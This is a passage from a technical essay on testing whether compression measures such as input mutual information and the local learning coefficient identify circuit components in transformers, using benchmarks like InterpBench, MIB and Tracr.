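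Researchers often score how well a measure predicts circuit membership with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen component from the circuit outranks a randomly chosen one from outside. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. With 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit and 118 outside it, the standard error is about 0.063, so an AUROC below about 0.62 is not significant. The circuit is also an uncertain standard. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* calls it the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field, but gives it only a partial pass on whether the claim is well defined, with task specificity as the weakest point.

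### Models with known circuits

The last test is whether the measure separates used from unused components in a model whose circuit is known. Researchers have built several test beds for interpretability methods, though not all of them contain a known circuit:

| Test bed | What is known | Main limit for testing compression |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | The program that a compiler turned into weights | Most weights and activations are zero |
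| InterpBench | The circuit that training imposed on the model | Unused components hardly vary |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | How faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce an ordinary model | No known circuit in ordinary models |
| Sparse Transformer | The few MLP neurons active at each token | The circuits themselves come from ablation |

*Tracr* (2023) compiles human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what each part does. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues object that these compiled transformers are unlike trained ones, because no features share directions and most weights and activations are zero. An unused head that always writes zero has an I(X;T) of 0, so almost any measure could identify it as unused.

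InterpBench tries to keep the known circuit while making the weights more realistic. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified indirect-object circuit. Training combines three demands:

1. The model must give the right answers.
2. Each step of the known program corresponds to a component of the model. When the same step takes its value from another input in both the program and the model, their outputs must still agree.
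3. When a component with no step assigned to it takes its activation from another input, the model's answer must not change.

Earlier versions of this method did not include the third condition, and components outside the intended circuit often affected the answer. The 16 main models were trained until the second and third conditions held on all validation examples.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues used these 16 models to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC outperformed subnetwork probing on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004), and its AUROC was higher in roughly 74% of pairings between their results. Ordinary edge attribution patching did poorly, perhaps because these models have very small gradients. A version that averages gradients along a path between two inputs was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. They conclude that this version is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but failing to find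 a difference with 16 models is weak evidence that none exists.

Their models are tiny and each performs a single task. The separation between circuit and non-circuit components held when they replaced activations with averages or with values from other inputs, but not when they used zeros. This suggests that some components outside the circuit write a constant signal that the model needs.

The third training demand is a particular problem for an information measure because, according to Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, it makes the unused components constant on the task's inputs. Unused components then have lower I(X;T) than used ones, so a ranking from most to least compressed would put the unused ones first. A measure that only scores components higher for carrying more input information would pass, even though it can't distinguish useful information from useless information.

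A better test would add decoys, which are unused heads trained to encode the answer, or irrelevant details of the input, in directions that later components ignore. The third demand would still ensure that replacing a decoy's activation didn't change the output. If a measure ranked decoys that carry the answer as highly as the heads that supply it, it would have failed to distinguish information a head contains from information the model uses. Mechanistic Validity's *Information-Theoretic Evidence* likewise warns that a component can receive information about the task and never pass it on.

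Because the models are small, results also have to be pooled across layers. In a layer where the circuit uses one of four heads, a random ranking puts that head first a quarter of the time. Over 20 such layers, random rankings would get five right on average, and ten or more only 1.4% of the time. The indirect-object model in InterpBench is unsuitable for this comparison. It has six layers of four heads, but each step of its circuit occupies a whole layer, so a layer's heads are either all in the circuit or all outside it.

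The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, scores circuits in ordinary language models by their faithfulness instead of comparing them with a known circuit. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component, and MIB calculates the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). In the shared task, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested another method, RelP, on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 tasks. RelP replaces the gradient calculation in attribution patching, and it worked well for connections between heads and MLPs.

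Because MIB accepts any importance score, a researcher could submit compression estimates alone or combined with attribution scores. A good result would show that the measure selects circuits that are faithful under MIB's ablation, but not that these are the true circuits.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can write to the residual stream at any token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors. They used these vectors to compare two methods of recovering features. Transcoders, which imitate an MLP's whole calculation, recovered vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders, which only reconstruct the MLP's output.

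The true vectors don't show which neurons produce a given prediction. Korznikov and colleagues searched for these neurons by ablation, one prompt at a time. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons kept 95% of the probability of "eat", and zeroing them left 20%. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons kept 95%, with a median of 12.

These circuits are a poor match for I(X;T), which describes a component's behaviour over many prompts and is not defined for a single prompt. The neurons are also active so rarely that estimating it would take a lot of text. An average neuron is active at about one token in 1,024, so 10,000 tokens would contain only about ten examples of its activity, and whether it is active carries only about 0.011 bits. The attention heads are ordinary ones with no known role.

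None of the published scores described here is based on an estimate of a component's input information. The shared task mentions information flow routes, but that method scores each component's contribution to the residual stream and doesn't estimate mutual information.

### The local learning coefficient as a stand-in

I(X;T) is hard to estimate, so a substitute would be useful. Mechanistic Validity's *C05 — Information Bottleneck* proposes the local learning coefficient (LLC) as a "tractable proxy" for a circuit's capacity. It predicts that circuits that combine strong compression with good predictions will have a low LLC. The proposal reports no results and seems to contain two mistakes. It maximises I(T;Y) − βI(T;X) and describes β near 0 as maximal compression, but setting β to 0 removes the penalty on input information. It also takes a fall in the LLC after removing a head to mean that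 the head added no complexity, when a fall would suggest that it did.

The LLC describes a model's weights, not its activations. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by considering all the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set usually follows

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (In some cases there is an additional logarithmic factor.) Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying weights that good takes λ more bits. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the set is a disc with area πε, and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, then whenever one weight is close to zero the other can vary widely without much harm. Here λ is only 1/4. A low LLC therefore means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

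To estimate λ, researchers take small random steps around the trained weights w*, with a pull towards w* and towards low loss. The estimate is

λ̂ = nb × (average loss during the steps − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples and b sets how strongly the steps favour low loss. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it for a single head by keeping all the other weights fixed.

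Either the LLC or I(X;T) can be 0 while the other is positive. If no later component uses a head's output, changing the head's weights never affects the loss, so its LLC is 0 even if its output identifies every prompt. If a head writes a constant vector that later components depend on, its I(X;T) is 0, but its LLC can be positive because changing its weights would raise the loss.

In both examples, the LLC is closer to an ablation effect than to an amount of information. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say it can be interpreted as a kind of ablation that makes typical small changes to the weights instead of replacing an activation. In their two-layer model, ranking the 16 heads by LLC at the end of training gave nearly the same order as ranking them by resampling ablation. This is encouraging for the LLC as a predictor of ablation effects, although they give no correlation, and with 16 heads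 a correlation below about 0.5 would not be statistically significant. But heads with a higher LLC had larger effects, so if the LLC stood in for input information, less compressed heads would be the more important ones.

The theoretical link between the two quantities is incomplete. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues cite a result by Achille and Soatto that the information in a network's weights limits how much its activations can reveal about the input. They suggest extending this result to the LLC, which would be new work. Even then, it would give only an upper limit, so a low LLC might imply low input information, but a high LLC would be compatible with any amount.

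The LLC estimates also need checking. Lau and colleagues' estimates matched the theoretical values in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values, such as 7 and 8.5, for a very small nonlinear model. For most other networks, including large transformers, nobody knows the true value. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits for three-layer networks, but some are far from the known values. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore trust how their estimates rank the heads, but not the estimates themselves.

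The sampling procedure adds further uncertainty. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers on linear networks and found that one with adaptive step sizes was the most accurate. It also points out that existing convergence proofs for such samplers rely on assumptions that neural networks probably violate. The estimate also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss. If a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, the remaining weights are probably not at a local minimum of the ablated model's loss. Nearby weights could then have a lower loss, which could even make the estimate negative.

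Some evidence supports LLC estimates in larger models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by storing their weights with fewer and fewer bits. The higher a model's estimated LLC, the less its weights could be compressed this way, and the relation was linear over much of training. But this compression applies to the weights and doesn't measure how much information about the prompt a head's activation contains.

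A direct test would estimate the LLC and I(X;T) for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, using activations with a fixed amount of noise, and compare the two rankings within each layer. If the LLC predicted ablation effects but didn't correlate with I(X;T), it would be useful for ranking heads, but this would not be evidence that compression identifies the important ones.
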